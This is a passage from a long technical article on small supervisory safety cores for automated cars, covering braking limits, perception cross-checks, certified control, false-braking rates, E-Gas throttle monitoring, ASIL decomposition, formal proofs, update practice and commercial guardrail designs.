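with the angle in radians. The limit for 50 metres of clear road is then about 61 km/h. This assumes that the brakes use all the remaining grip perfectly, so a real core would need a lower one. A downhill slope of 5% would take away roughly another 0.5 m/s² of braking.

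The core also has to know about the bend in advance. A car arriving at 100 km/h must react about 69 metres before the bend to be down to 61 km/h when it gets there. And it has to estimate the grip, which a car can measure well only by using it. (Koopman and colleagues suggest brief test applications of the brakes.)

The fallback also needs a controller that keeps steering through the bend. Without one, the car continues straight and is a metre off course after 13 metres.

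### A vehicle approaching from behind

Under RSS, the rear driver has to keep the gap, but the front car should not brake harder than the b_max that the driver behind is entitled to assume. A core that brakes at 10 m/s² when others expect at most 8 m/s² violates the assumption they used to set their safe distance.

Within that limit, braking more gently greatly reduces the gap the driver behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 64 metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s², 14 metres are enough. But the front car then takes 113 metres to stop instead of 56, so its core can brake gently only if it detects the danger about twice as far away.

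Once the car has stopped at the end of a queue, limiting its speed or braking cannot protect it from a lorry approaching too fast from behind. It could only move forward or aside. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately do not require a car to speed up for one approaching from behind, because it may have to brake for a car ahead at the same moment. Such a requirement would force the core to weigh both dangers together instead of dealing with each neighbour separately.

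## What the core must perceive, and the cost of false braking

The calculations in a supervisory core take only a few lines of code, but each one requires a measured distance or speed. Identifying what is on the road from camera images or laser echoes is among the most complicated things a car's software does. The core can get this information from the driving system or use its own sensors and perception software.

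A core that relies on the driving system's perception inherits its errors. If the driving system misses a lorry, the core's input shows a clear road, and the core correctly calculates that the car may continue. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three, the software failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her. A core that used the same perception would probably not have braked in any of the four. The core also inherits false detections, as in Tesla's 2021 release, when emergency braking reacted to errors in the camera networks.

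Some limits need no perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping function with a cap on its steering force. The cap prevents a violent swerve, and the driver corrects milder errors. From Level 3 upwards, such a cap is not enough, because the driver may not correct even mild errors in time.

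### A separate sensor with simple processing

In Perception Simplex, the core has its own program for reading the lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. The beams leave the scanner at fixed angles, one above the other. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land form a nearly horizontal line, and where a beam hits the back of a car, the line turns sharply upwards. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the program treats the point as part of an obstacle. It doesn't identify the obstacle, because the car should avoid hitting it whatever it is.

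Because the method is plain geometry, engineers can prove what it will detect. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the scanner and its position on the car. The required height increases with distance because the beams spread apart. For a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the researchers calculated a safe speed of 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). At that speed the car needs about 21 metres to stop, although the scanner's range is 100 metres.

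Bansal and colleagues also ran the program on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's public data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 of the detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split into pieces, so they counted no missed obstacles. If all 7,565 obstacles were independent, this result would rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicle appears in consecutive frames.

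Weather is a harder limit because, by the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With 10 metres of range, the simulated car could drive at about 44 km/h, and with 1 metre it could hardly move. Radar works better in fog and measures speed directly, but its coarser picture makes it harder to tell a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

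This core also catches only one kind of error. It brakes when the driving system has failed to report an obstacle, and releases the brakes once the system reports it, even if the car then hits it. The researchers defend this with the example of a deer, since hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car. But the core also wouldn't stop the planner from driving into a stopped lorry that the system has reported. The proof doesn't cover obstacles that don't exist either.

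Bansal and colleagues' later core uses the driving system's lane markings. They let the core use an output from the driving system only if that output neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the core and the detector relied on the same preprocessing stage, for example, a single fault could disable both the detector and its safeguard. But under this rule, lane and obstacle detection still count as independent when both work from the same camera image.

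### Cross-checks between sensors

Engineers can program a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar to brake only when at least two of the sensors detect an obstacle. An error in one sensor then causes neither false braking nor a failure to brake. Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with invented figures. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A cautious estimate of their miss rates is 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

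Independent sensor failures matter more than the number of sensors. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 is hard for every sensor to detect, perhaps because heavy spray hides the pedestrian. The combined miss rate is then about 1 in 9,000, ten times worse, and the 1,000 encounters would probably not have revealed it. Voting also doesn't keep the core small if the camera's vote comes from a neural network.

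If either sensor can trigger braking alone, a second sensor adds its own false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures in simulated drives where only the second channel detects a ghost object. A single-channel car was unaffected, while two designs with a fixed intervention braked hard.

Cross-checks can also help locate a fault. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compare the outputs of different perception modules and use the pattern of disagreements to identify which one has failed. They tested this in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A core that could identify a failed sensor could ignore that sensor instead of stopping the car.

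### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, divide the work differently. The driving system has to supply evidence that its next action is safe, and the core only checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it. They make three demands on a core, which they call a monitor:

- It is verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
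- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions. Making a crash less severe is not enough if the core could have prevented it.

They argue that a core with its own perception cannot meet all three. Snow is an example. If the core brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points come from something nearby, it misses a motorcycle that fills less of the view. If it brakes for far fewer points, snowflakes can stop the car on an empty road. A program that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this but be much harder to verify.

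In certified control, the driving system does the filtering and submits a certificate for the action of driving on:

1. The lidar signs its measurements, so that no other software can alter or invent them.
2. The driving system removes points that have few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes.
3. It arranges the remaining points in rows that cover the cross-section of the lane ahead, and sends them to the core with the proposed action.
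4. The core checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the rows reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed size.
5. If all the checks pass, the car drives on. Otherwise the core blocks the action.

The proof depends on limiting the gaps between points. If neighbouring points are at most 10 centimetres apart horizontally and vertically, any obstacle wider and taller than that must block the path to at least one of them. An obstacle within the stopping distance would make that point's measured distance too short, and the check would fail. If the driving system left the point out, by mistake or otherwise, it would create a gap that is too wide. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their code performs the checks correctly, and used a theorem prover to confirm the geometric step for up to about 100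 points.

The researchers tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The core had 32 lines of code and the driving software had 2,162. The core accepted certificates in the confetti when the way was clear. When the researchers altered the driving software so that it filtered out the cables along with the confetti, the core rejected the certificate. These tests show that the mechanism works, but the researchers give no error rates, and the test car did not sign its lidar points. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method.

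Lane markings are harder to certify because they are a convention rather than a physical obstacle. The core checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from real roads, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden behind queuing cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow to run ten times a second. Another test used two strips of tape as lane lines, with one on a raised platform to imitate a reflection on a concrete barrier that a Tesla had apparently mistaken for a lane line. A certificate that combined camera and lidar data exposed the false line because it was not on the ground.

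The researchers acknowledge several limits:

- The lidar certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, very thin object.
- The core checks each certificate separately, so it can't yet use evidence from earlier frames.
- The method requires a driving system whose decisions a logical argument can justify, which is a lot to ask of a single network that turns images directly into steering.
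- The core intervenes on a clear road if the driving system fails to produce a good certificate.

An update with a new snow filter that discards slightly too many lidar points could make every updated car brake on an empty road, even if the core is unchanged. The published check would also reject ordinary motorway driving, where the car ahead is often closer than the full stopping distance. To allow this, the core would need evidence of that car's speed, which a single set of lidar points doesn't contain.

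Few researchers seem to have extended the method to other kinds of perception. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) calls the method's use for recognising signs and objects uncertain. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies the same division between proposing and checking to robots that must stop at a set destination. Its guarantee covers a planned movement of limited length, with a verified braking manoeuvre in case the robot has to abandon the movement.

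### How false alarms add up

Suppose the core checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an obstacle that isn't there. If the errors are independent, the car brakes falsely once every 28 hours of driving on average. That is about once a month for somebody who drives an hour a day, and 18,000 times a day across a fleet of 500,000 cars driven that much. If the core needs to correct an error by the driving system once every 10,000 hours, there are 360 false brakings for every useful one.

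The usual remedy is to wait for confirmation over several checks. Take a much worse sensor, with a false detection in one check out of 1,000:

| Detections in a row before braking | Average time between false brakings | Added delay | Distance covered meanwhile at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 minutes | None | None |
| 2 | 28 hours | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | 28,000 hours | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 4 | 28 million hours | 0.3 s | 9 m |

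In the earlier example at 82 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds turned a stop just short of the obstacle into a collision at 27 km/h. The core has to allow for the delay by driving more slowly or braking from further away. Real obstacles can also fail the test. If the sensor detects a real obstacle in 95% of checks, it detects it in all of the first three checks only 86% of the time.

The table also assumes that errors are independent between checks, but often they aren't. A steel plate in the road looks much the same a tenth of a second later. If one false detection in 100 lasts for three checks or more, requiring three detections in a row still allows a false braking about every three hours, instead of every 28,000 hours.

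*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that this rule, set to require an object in three consecutive frames, reduced false emergency braking by 63.7% in a test with false lidar objects. If the errors had been independent from frame to frame, the rule would have removed almost all of them. An attacker's fake objects presumably persist longer than natural errors, so the rule may work better in normal driving.

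Engineers can also limit false alarms over a whole trip instead of at each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence that a learned safety margin no longer holds, and raises an alarm only when the evidence passes a threshold. The threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm during an episode, such as a trip, below a set value. If that value were 1 in 1,000 and each trip lasted an hour, false alarms would occur at most about once per 1,000 hours, however often the monitor checked. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and a car approaching an obstacle may not have time for the monitor to accumulate enough evidence.

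### Evidence from emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing to a supervisory core in ordinary vehicles. The public evidence on its errors is mostly complaints. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler lorries whose brakes may have reacted to objects that weren't there. The agency reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. It upgraded the investigation in October 2025. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the lorry by five miles per hour (8 km/h). A braking system from another supplier had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models, so the problem isn't inherent in emergency braking.

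These figures don't include a rate per hour of driving. If each lorry drove 2,000 hours a year for three years, the 347 reports would be one per 4 million hours. The true rate of false braking must be higher, perhaps much higher, because drivers don't report every brief jolt. Still, a core that braked falsely every 28 hours would be unsellable. NHTSA is also investigating injury crashes involving Honda's Insight and Passport, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

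A larger set of complaints concerns Tesla's cruise control and Autopilot, not its emergency braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports from 695,000 cars, or 37 per 1,000. In a typical report, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the pavement. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

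Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link between false braking and the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released two updates to address the problem in early 2022, and only 19 incidents were reported in 2025. The complaints illustrate how a change in perception can cause false braking across a fleet, and how later software can probably reduce it.

Missed activations are easier to test because engineers can stage the danger. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported on tests that AAA, the American motoring association, ran on four new cars. Emergency braking prevented collisions in standardised junction scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

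The American performance standard covers missed braking more thoroughly than false braking. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the system to work between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. The standard includes only two tests for false activation. If such a test lasts ten seconds, a core with a one-in-a-million chance of error per check has a 99.99% chance of passing it.

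In *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024), carmakers say the rule would lead to more needless braking. They have a reason to object because they would pay for compliance, but there is a real mechanism behind their claim. In the earlier example at 108 km/h, the car needed 84 metres to stop but only 51 to steer around the obstacle. In the 33 metres between those two points, the system has to brake for an obstacle that the driver may be about to avoid.

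### Monitors for learned driving systems

Networks that plan the car's path directly from sensor data make the perception problem harder, because they may not produce a list of obstacles for a core to check. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for the safety of these networks consists mainly of benchmark scores, not formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need a monitor or limits around the network.

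Some researchers make the monitor a learned system too. *EvoEye* (2026) compares a learned monitor with simple rules in simulation. In one set of scenarios, the learned monitor scored 64.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of how many dangers it caught and how many of its alarms were right. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules scored 31.2, and a time-to-collision threshold scored 25.9. The learned monitor took only about 6 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor. But at least a fifth of its alarms were false, and it is no easier to verify than other neural networks.

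*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Its monitors look for contradictions between the reasoning and the path, such as when a model writes that it will stop and then plans to continue. The study compares a simple rule-based monitor with large language models as judges, and measures whether each can keep up with ten plans a second. This kind of check needs no separate perception, but it can't catch a model that fails to detect a pedestrian and then reasons consistently as if the road were empty.

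### Braking late or keeping a wide margin

A core can wait to brake until a collision is imminent. The obstacle is then close, the sensors detect it clearly and few harmless explanations for the readings remain, so false braking should be rare. The benefit depends on speed. Suppose the core reacts one second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, and the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. A car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h, and one travelling at 100 km/h would hit it at about 77 km/h. By Jackson and colleagues' standard, this core isn't sensitive, because earlier braking could have prevented both crashes.

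A core with wide margins can prevent them, but it has to recognise obstacles from much further away. At 108 km/h it needs 84 metres to stop, while the simple lidar method was certain to detect the 0.75-metre obstacle only within about 21 metres. Detecting obstacles at longer range requires better sensors or more complicated software, and it makes the core more likely to mistake a sign or a car in the next lane for a danger.

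Which core is safer depends on how good the driving system already is. Suppose the driving system makes an error that would injure somebody once per million hours, the core prevents all of these injuries, and one false braking in 10,000 injures somebody. The core then does more good than harm only if it brakes falsely less than once per 100 hours. If a better driving system makes such an error only once per 10 million hours, the limit becomes once per 1,000 hours. An update that improves the driving system could therefore make an unchanged core do more harm than good.

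The two positions are easier to reconcile if the core brakes gradually, as a safety filter does. Gentle braking at the edge of a wide margin does little harm if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, and the core can reserve full braking for a confirmed obstacle at close range. This seems the best choice for a robotaxi, which has no driver to act while the core waits. The case for waiting is stronger in a car with an attentive driver, who may already be steering around the obstacle.

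## How the core is kept small, separate and unchanged

A supervisory core with good sensors and a correct formula can still fail to brake, for instance because the driving system is using all of the processor's time. Engineers therefore have to separate the core from the driving system, so that a fault in that system can't stop the core from running or block its command to the brakes. Carmakers solved a similar problem in engine control decades ago.

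### What the core must not share

| Shared resource | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The driving system overwrites the core's stored values | Hardware that stops each program from writing outside its own memory |
| Processor time | An endless loop leaves the core no time to run | Time slots reserved for the core, or a separate chip |
| Power supply | A short circuit in the main computer pulls the voltage down for both | A separate supply with its own voltage monitor |
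| Clock | The clock slows down, and the core checks too seldom | A separate clock, compared with a second one |
| Path to the brakes | The driving system floods the network with messages | A separate line to a brake unit that gives the core priority |

A slow clock is easy to overlook. If it runs at half speed, a core designed to check the road ten times a second checks it only five times. At 20 metres per second, the car then travels 4 metres between checks instead of 2. The core can't detect the error if it measures time by the same clock.

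A failure can spread from one part to another, or a single cause can make both parts fail. Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* explains that the ISO 26262 term "freedom from interference" covers only failures that spread. Memory protection and reserved time slots can provide it for two programs on a single chip, but both programs stop if the chip overheats. Independence is stricter. According to exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, engineers test it by asking whether a single event or cause could defeat both parts.

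Separation also limits how manufacturers can use the large central computers in new cars. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) notes that integrity levels restrict which functions can share a processor, and that safety properties can differ between regions of the same chip's memory. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry, describes a "maximum ASIL design", in which all the software on a control unit meets the highest level that any of it needs, and a "mixed ASIL design", in which the levels differ and engineers have to keep the programs apart. Only the mixed design is realistic when a large neural network runs on the same computer.

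The car also needs a way to detect when the core itself stops. A watchdog is a timer in separate hardware that acts when a program fails to report on time. The brake unit can do a similar job. It could, for example, check for a message from the core every tenth of a second and start to slow the car after three are missed. The driving system then couldn't cut off the core's messages without stopping the car, though a loose connector would stop the car too.

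### E-Gas, a monitor for the accelerator

Older cars had a cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Once software controlled the throttle, a fault could make the car accelerate by itself. German carmakers agreed on a common way to prevent this, called E-Gas. According to Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, drive-by-wire systems have used it since the 1990s. An engineer's blog post, *EGAS Architecture Concept*, describes its three levels, which have nothing to do with the SAE levels:

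- Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal and sets the air, fuel and ignition.
- Level 2 monitors the output of Level 1 and reacts if the engine produces too much torque.
- Level 3 monitors the computer. A separate chip sends the processor questions and checks the answers.

Level 2 needs only an upper limit on torque and an estimate of the actual torque, so it can be much simpler than Level 1, which has to calculate how to run the engine well.

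*Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), a Porsche patent, describes a monitor that responds if a fault opens the throttle while the driver's foot is off the pedal. The monitor calculates the highest acceptable torque from the pedal position, and the actual torque from measurements such as engine speed and air flow. If the actual torque stays above that limit for about half a second, the monitor cuts the air supply to a minimum. A car accelerating at 3 m/s² gains about 5 km/h in that time.

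A defective processor might get both the engine control and the monitoring wrong. Level 3 covers this case because such a processor should eventually give the separate chip a wrong or late answer. The separate chip then shuts off the engine's actuators without the processor's help. Texas Instruments (2022) suggests running Levels 1 and 2 on different processing units of one of its chips, with Level 3 outside that chip.

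The half-second wait prevents the monitor from reacting to brief disturbances, but it also made some faults harder to detect. Traction control and the rev limiter routinely reduce torque for short periods. Gruenter reports trials in which these reductions kept the monitor from detecting a fault, in extreme cases for more than a minute. Presumably each drop in torque reset the monitor's fault counter.

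Suppose the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds and acts when the counter reaches 50. If the torque is repeatedly too high for four checks and acceptable for the fifth, a counter that resets at each acceptable check never gets past 4. Gruenter's solution subtracts a fixed amount instead. If the counter loses 1 at every fifth check, it reaches 50 after about 0.8 seconds. In practical trials, the new method took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds despite the interruptions.

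This example shows that a small core can still have defects. Each function did what its designers intended, and the problem arose only when the functions acted at the same time.

The E-Gas guidelines also require the car to test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle, so that a broken switch is noticed before the car needs it. Another guideline makes the control unit that sends a torque request responsible for its content, while the receiver checks only that the message is intact and current. If a brake unit works the same way, it will carry out an unnecessary braking request as long as the message passes those checks, so the core has to check the request before the brake unit receives it.

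Electric cars have no throttle, but they can use the same kind of monitor. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2012) describes torque monitoring in an electric car built by the engineering company FEV. In the first measurements, the monitor reacted fast enough to keep unintended torque from making the car uncontrollable.

A core for automated driving has to do more than an engine monitor, which can cut the torque and leave the driver to steer and brake. A core in a robotaxi has to do the braking itself, so it needs electrical power, working brakes and usually some steering. The blog post recommends the E-Gas arrangement for functions up to ASIL B, and two monitored processing channels for ASIL C and D.

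### Dividing a safety requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers can divide one safety requirement between two parts, which can each have a lower integrity level than the original. This is called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. A requirement at level D can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. With the last option, a small core must meet the requirement at level D, and the complex driving system needs no integrity level for that requirement.

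The division is valid only if each part can achieve the safety goal by itself and the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, both keep the original level. For example, rating the core "D" and the driving system "QM" is not valid if they share a power supply whose failure disables both.

In BMW's lane-keeping example, the simple cap on steering force has to meet ASIL D, while the milder errors that the driver is left to handle are typically rated only QM. Engineers can show in road tests that these errors are rare enough, for example one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours.

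For BMW's Level 3 system, however, Werling and colleagues could not lower the level of the separate camera, lidar and radar channels, because each sometimes misses an object and so cannot meet the original requirement alone. They regard this as a limitation of the standard, since their voting design keeps an error in one channel from affecting the car.

The complaint is reasonable for three channels that vote, but the strict rule makes sense for a core. A core that catches nine out of ten of the driving system's errors does not by itself keep the car from hitting things, so it can't justify lowering the driving system to QM. Engineers can choose a narrower requirement that the core can always meet, such as never letting the car exceed the speed from which it can stop within the road confirmed to be clear. But if the driving system's own camera network confirms that the road is clear, that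 network becomes part of the safety function and needs the high safety level too.

Updates can also remove independence that existed when the car was new, for example by making both parts rely on the same map. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on verifying independence and diversity while the system is running, so that new components can join it safely.

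### What a formal proof covers

The braking model by Slagel and colleagues at NASA is small enough to set out in full. The property they prove is that a vehicle never comes closer to a wall than a chosen distance. They assume that:

- the vehicle starts at rest, far enough from the wall;
- the driving controller can choose any acceleration up to a maximum, A;
- the brakes slow the vehicle at the same rate, A, as soon as the core takes over;
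- the core knows the exact position and speed, and never waits longer than a fixed interval between checks.

Suppose A is 4 m/s² and the vehicle has 100 metres before it reaches the forbidden zone. If the driving controller accelerates as hard as it can, the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s after 50 metres, and it needs the other 50 to stop. The core has to take over before this halfway point, because the vehicle may pass it just after a check.

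The proof has three steps. The first shows that the vehicle is safe at the start. The second shows that, whatever the driving controller does between checks, when the core takes over the vehicle is still safe and the fallback can still stop it. The third shows that braking from there keeps the vehicle out of the forbidden zone.

The driving controller appears only in the second step of the proof, and only as a limit on acceleration. The proof therefore remains valid when a new neural network replaces the old one, which is the main advantage of an unchanged core. But an update that unlocks more motor power would invalidate the proof, even if the core and the controller did not change.

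The model has no slope, wet road or brake delay, and the wall doesn't move. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues extended the method to three drone examples, including one in which a drone follows another that it doesn't control. Neither study tries to solve the problems of putting such a core into an industrial product.

One of those problems is that the proof is about equations, while the car runs machine code that rounds numbers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, solved much of this problem. Their tools generated the core's checks from a proved model and translated them into machine code, with a proof for every step. The model covers a vehicle that follows a planned path and keeps to speed limits. It assumes perfect sensors and a path free of obstacles.

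The core checks whether the model allows the proposed command and whether the vehicle is moving as the model predicts. If the second check fails, the core brakes, but the full guarantee no longer applies.

In a driving simulator, the command check failed at most 4.7% of the time. The check on the vehicle's motion failed much more often. With the smoother of the two kinds of controller, the motion check's failure rate ranged from 4% on a slow course with tight turns to 66% on a fast one, where the car averaged about 106 km/h. The car never violated the safety property, but on the fast course the proof applied to only about a third of the driving.

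*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022), a later study with some of the same researchers, also found that effects missing from the model made it hard for a vehicle to satisfy the proved check all the time. In their design, the fallback takes over only if a second calculation predicts a collision in the near future. This reduces interventions, but the car sometimes drives without the long-term guarantee. They tested the design only in a simulator for model racing cars.

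### Why the core has to change sometimes

A core may contain a defect, as the E-Gas monitor did, or it may become wrong when the car changes. Suppose a core assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the owner fits tyres that allow only 5. In the earlier example with 50 metres of clear road, the core would still permit 82 km/h, although the correct limit is now 75.

New roads and speeds have a larger effect. With the original tyres, the car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 103 metres from 120 km/h. To extend a traffic-jam system to normal motorway speeds, a manufacturer therefore has to raise a number in the core and also give it sensors and detection software that work nearly four times as far ahead.

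Security problems can also force a change to the core. A core that accepts signed updates or signed sensor data depends on keys that attackers may steal and on cryptography that may weaken during the car's life. Engineers can keep the code that checks signatures separate from the code that decides when to brake, so that a security fix doesn't change the braking logic.

Many changes affect only the core's settings. Bohrer and colleagues proved their result for every positive value of the braking rate, the delay and the path tolerance, so engineers could adapt the core to weaker brakes without a new proof. They would still have to measure the car's actual braking rate, because the proof also holds for values that don't match the car.

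### How to update the core

After any change to the core's logic, engineers should verify all of it again. Bohrer and colleagues' two finished proofs run in 23 and 73 seconds on an ordinary processor, but finding them took 868 manual interactions with the theorem prover, and a changed model may need more. Engineers also have to test the new core on the real hardware, with every version of the driving system still in use.

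The manufacturer should not update the core and the driving system at the same time. If it updates only one, engineers can still rely on the other's driving record. They also don't have to work out which of two updates is responsible if the car begins to brake needlessly.

An update to the core also needs longer stages, because a faulty core may show no symptoms until the driving system makes a mistake. Suppose the driving system makes an error that needs correcting once per 10,000 hours, and the new core misses one in ten of these errors. A missed intervention then occurs once per 100,000 hours. A cohort of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Engineers can learn faster by first running the new core alongside the old one, without giving the new core control of the brakes, and studying every disagreement between them.

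A workshop check is more useful for an update to the core than for most updates. With the driving system disconnected, a technician can confirm at walking pace that the core still stops the car. They can also check the tyres, the brakes and the aim of the core's sensors. But many owners would not bring their cars in, so the manufacturer may have to send an urgent repair over the air, with an automatic brake test the next time the car starts. Until a car has the repair, the manufacturer can limit the speed at which its driving system operates or switch the system off.

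### When the fault is below the core

The core's command has to pass through the brake control unit, which turns it into pressure at the wheels. The software fault in the 2025 Volvo case was in that unit, and Volvo told NHTSA that it also affected "brake support functions".

A car with this fault could fail to brake even if its supervisory core were perfect. As the car gained speed on a long descent, the core would correctly calculate that it was going too fast for the next bend and request braking at 5 m/s². The brake unit would receive the request but build up no pressure. The core could detect within a few tenths of a second that the car wasn't slowing down, but sending the request again wouldn't help. The core's proof doesn't cover this case because it holds only if the brakes work.

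The E-Gas rule of testing the shut-off path in every driving cycle would not have caught this fault, because the brakes worked when the car started and failed only after about 100 seconds of coasting. Repeated light test braking during a descent might have revealed the fault earlier, but engineers would have had to suspect that coasting could disable the brakes.

A core would have a better chance of stopping the car if it had a second way to slow it. Suppose the electric motor can supply 1.5 m/s² of braking. On a 5% downhill slope, about 1 m/s² of this remains, so the car needs about 96 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Working brakes that supply 6 m/s² would stop it in about 18 metres. However, the motor may not be available in the same emergency. The Volvo that crashed in California was speeding up in its last five seconds, so its motor evidently wasn't slowing it enough. The core could also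 use the electric parking brake, but in many cars the same brake control unit operates it.

The better protection is to treat the brake unit's software as part of the core. Its updates then need the same full verification and slow release, and the manufacturer shouldn't bundle them with a fix for a reversing camera. A manufacturer can also install a second brake unit, but if both run the same software, one fault can make both lose pressure on the same descent.

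## Supervisory layers in cars and robotaxis on the road

Several companies now pair learned driving software with a separate layer that checks its plans. Most public information about these layers comes from the companies themselves, which describe the general design but leave out much of what an engineer would need to compare it with a small, unchanging core.

A research car in Munich comes closer to such a core than the commercial designs do. According to *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), its main computer plans the path and steers, using sensors on the roof. It sends the planned path to a small second computer, which uses its own lidar to check the road along that path and can apply the brakes. This lidar is mounted low at the front and covers spots near the car that the roof lidar can miss.

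### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA supplies driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system does the core driving, using a learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions without hand-written steps in between. NVIDIA runs what it calls a "parallel classical safety stack" alongside it, and describes the same pairing in the new S-Class. The CLA's software can follow a route through a city from one address to another, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. NVIDIA expected it on American roads by the end of 2026.

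In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) describes an end-to-end model that proposes a plan while a modular stack does its own perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails either validate the end-to-end plan or substitute a fallback plan. This is roughly the Simplex design, except that the fallback seems to come from a complete driving program rather than a simple braking controller.

The guardrails follow fixed rules. In June 2026, NVIDIA described them as deterministic functions that stay within defined bounds. The same software package includes perception and driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind-spot monitoring. Most of the functions NVIDIA lists only warn a driver, so they don't help in a robotaxi. The operating system underneath meets ASIL D, but the guardrails don't automatically inherit that rating. Another software layer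 isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere on the computer.

NVIDIA doesn't say how large the guardrails are. Its count of 7 million lines of safety-assessed code covers the whole platform, so it can't be compared directly with the 32-line core of the toy car used to test certified control. NVIDIA also claims redundant sensing but doesn't specify whether the safety stack has a sensor of its own. If both stacks depend on the same camera, low sun can blind both. NVIDIA's platform documents may describe parts that the CLA doesn't use.

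### Waymo

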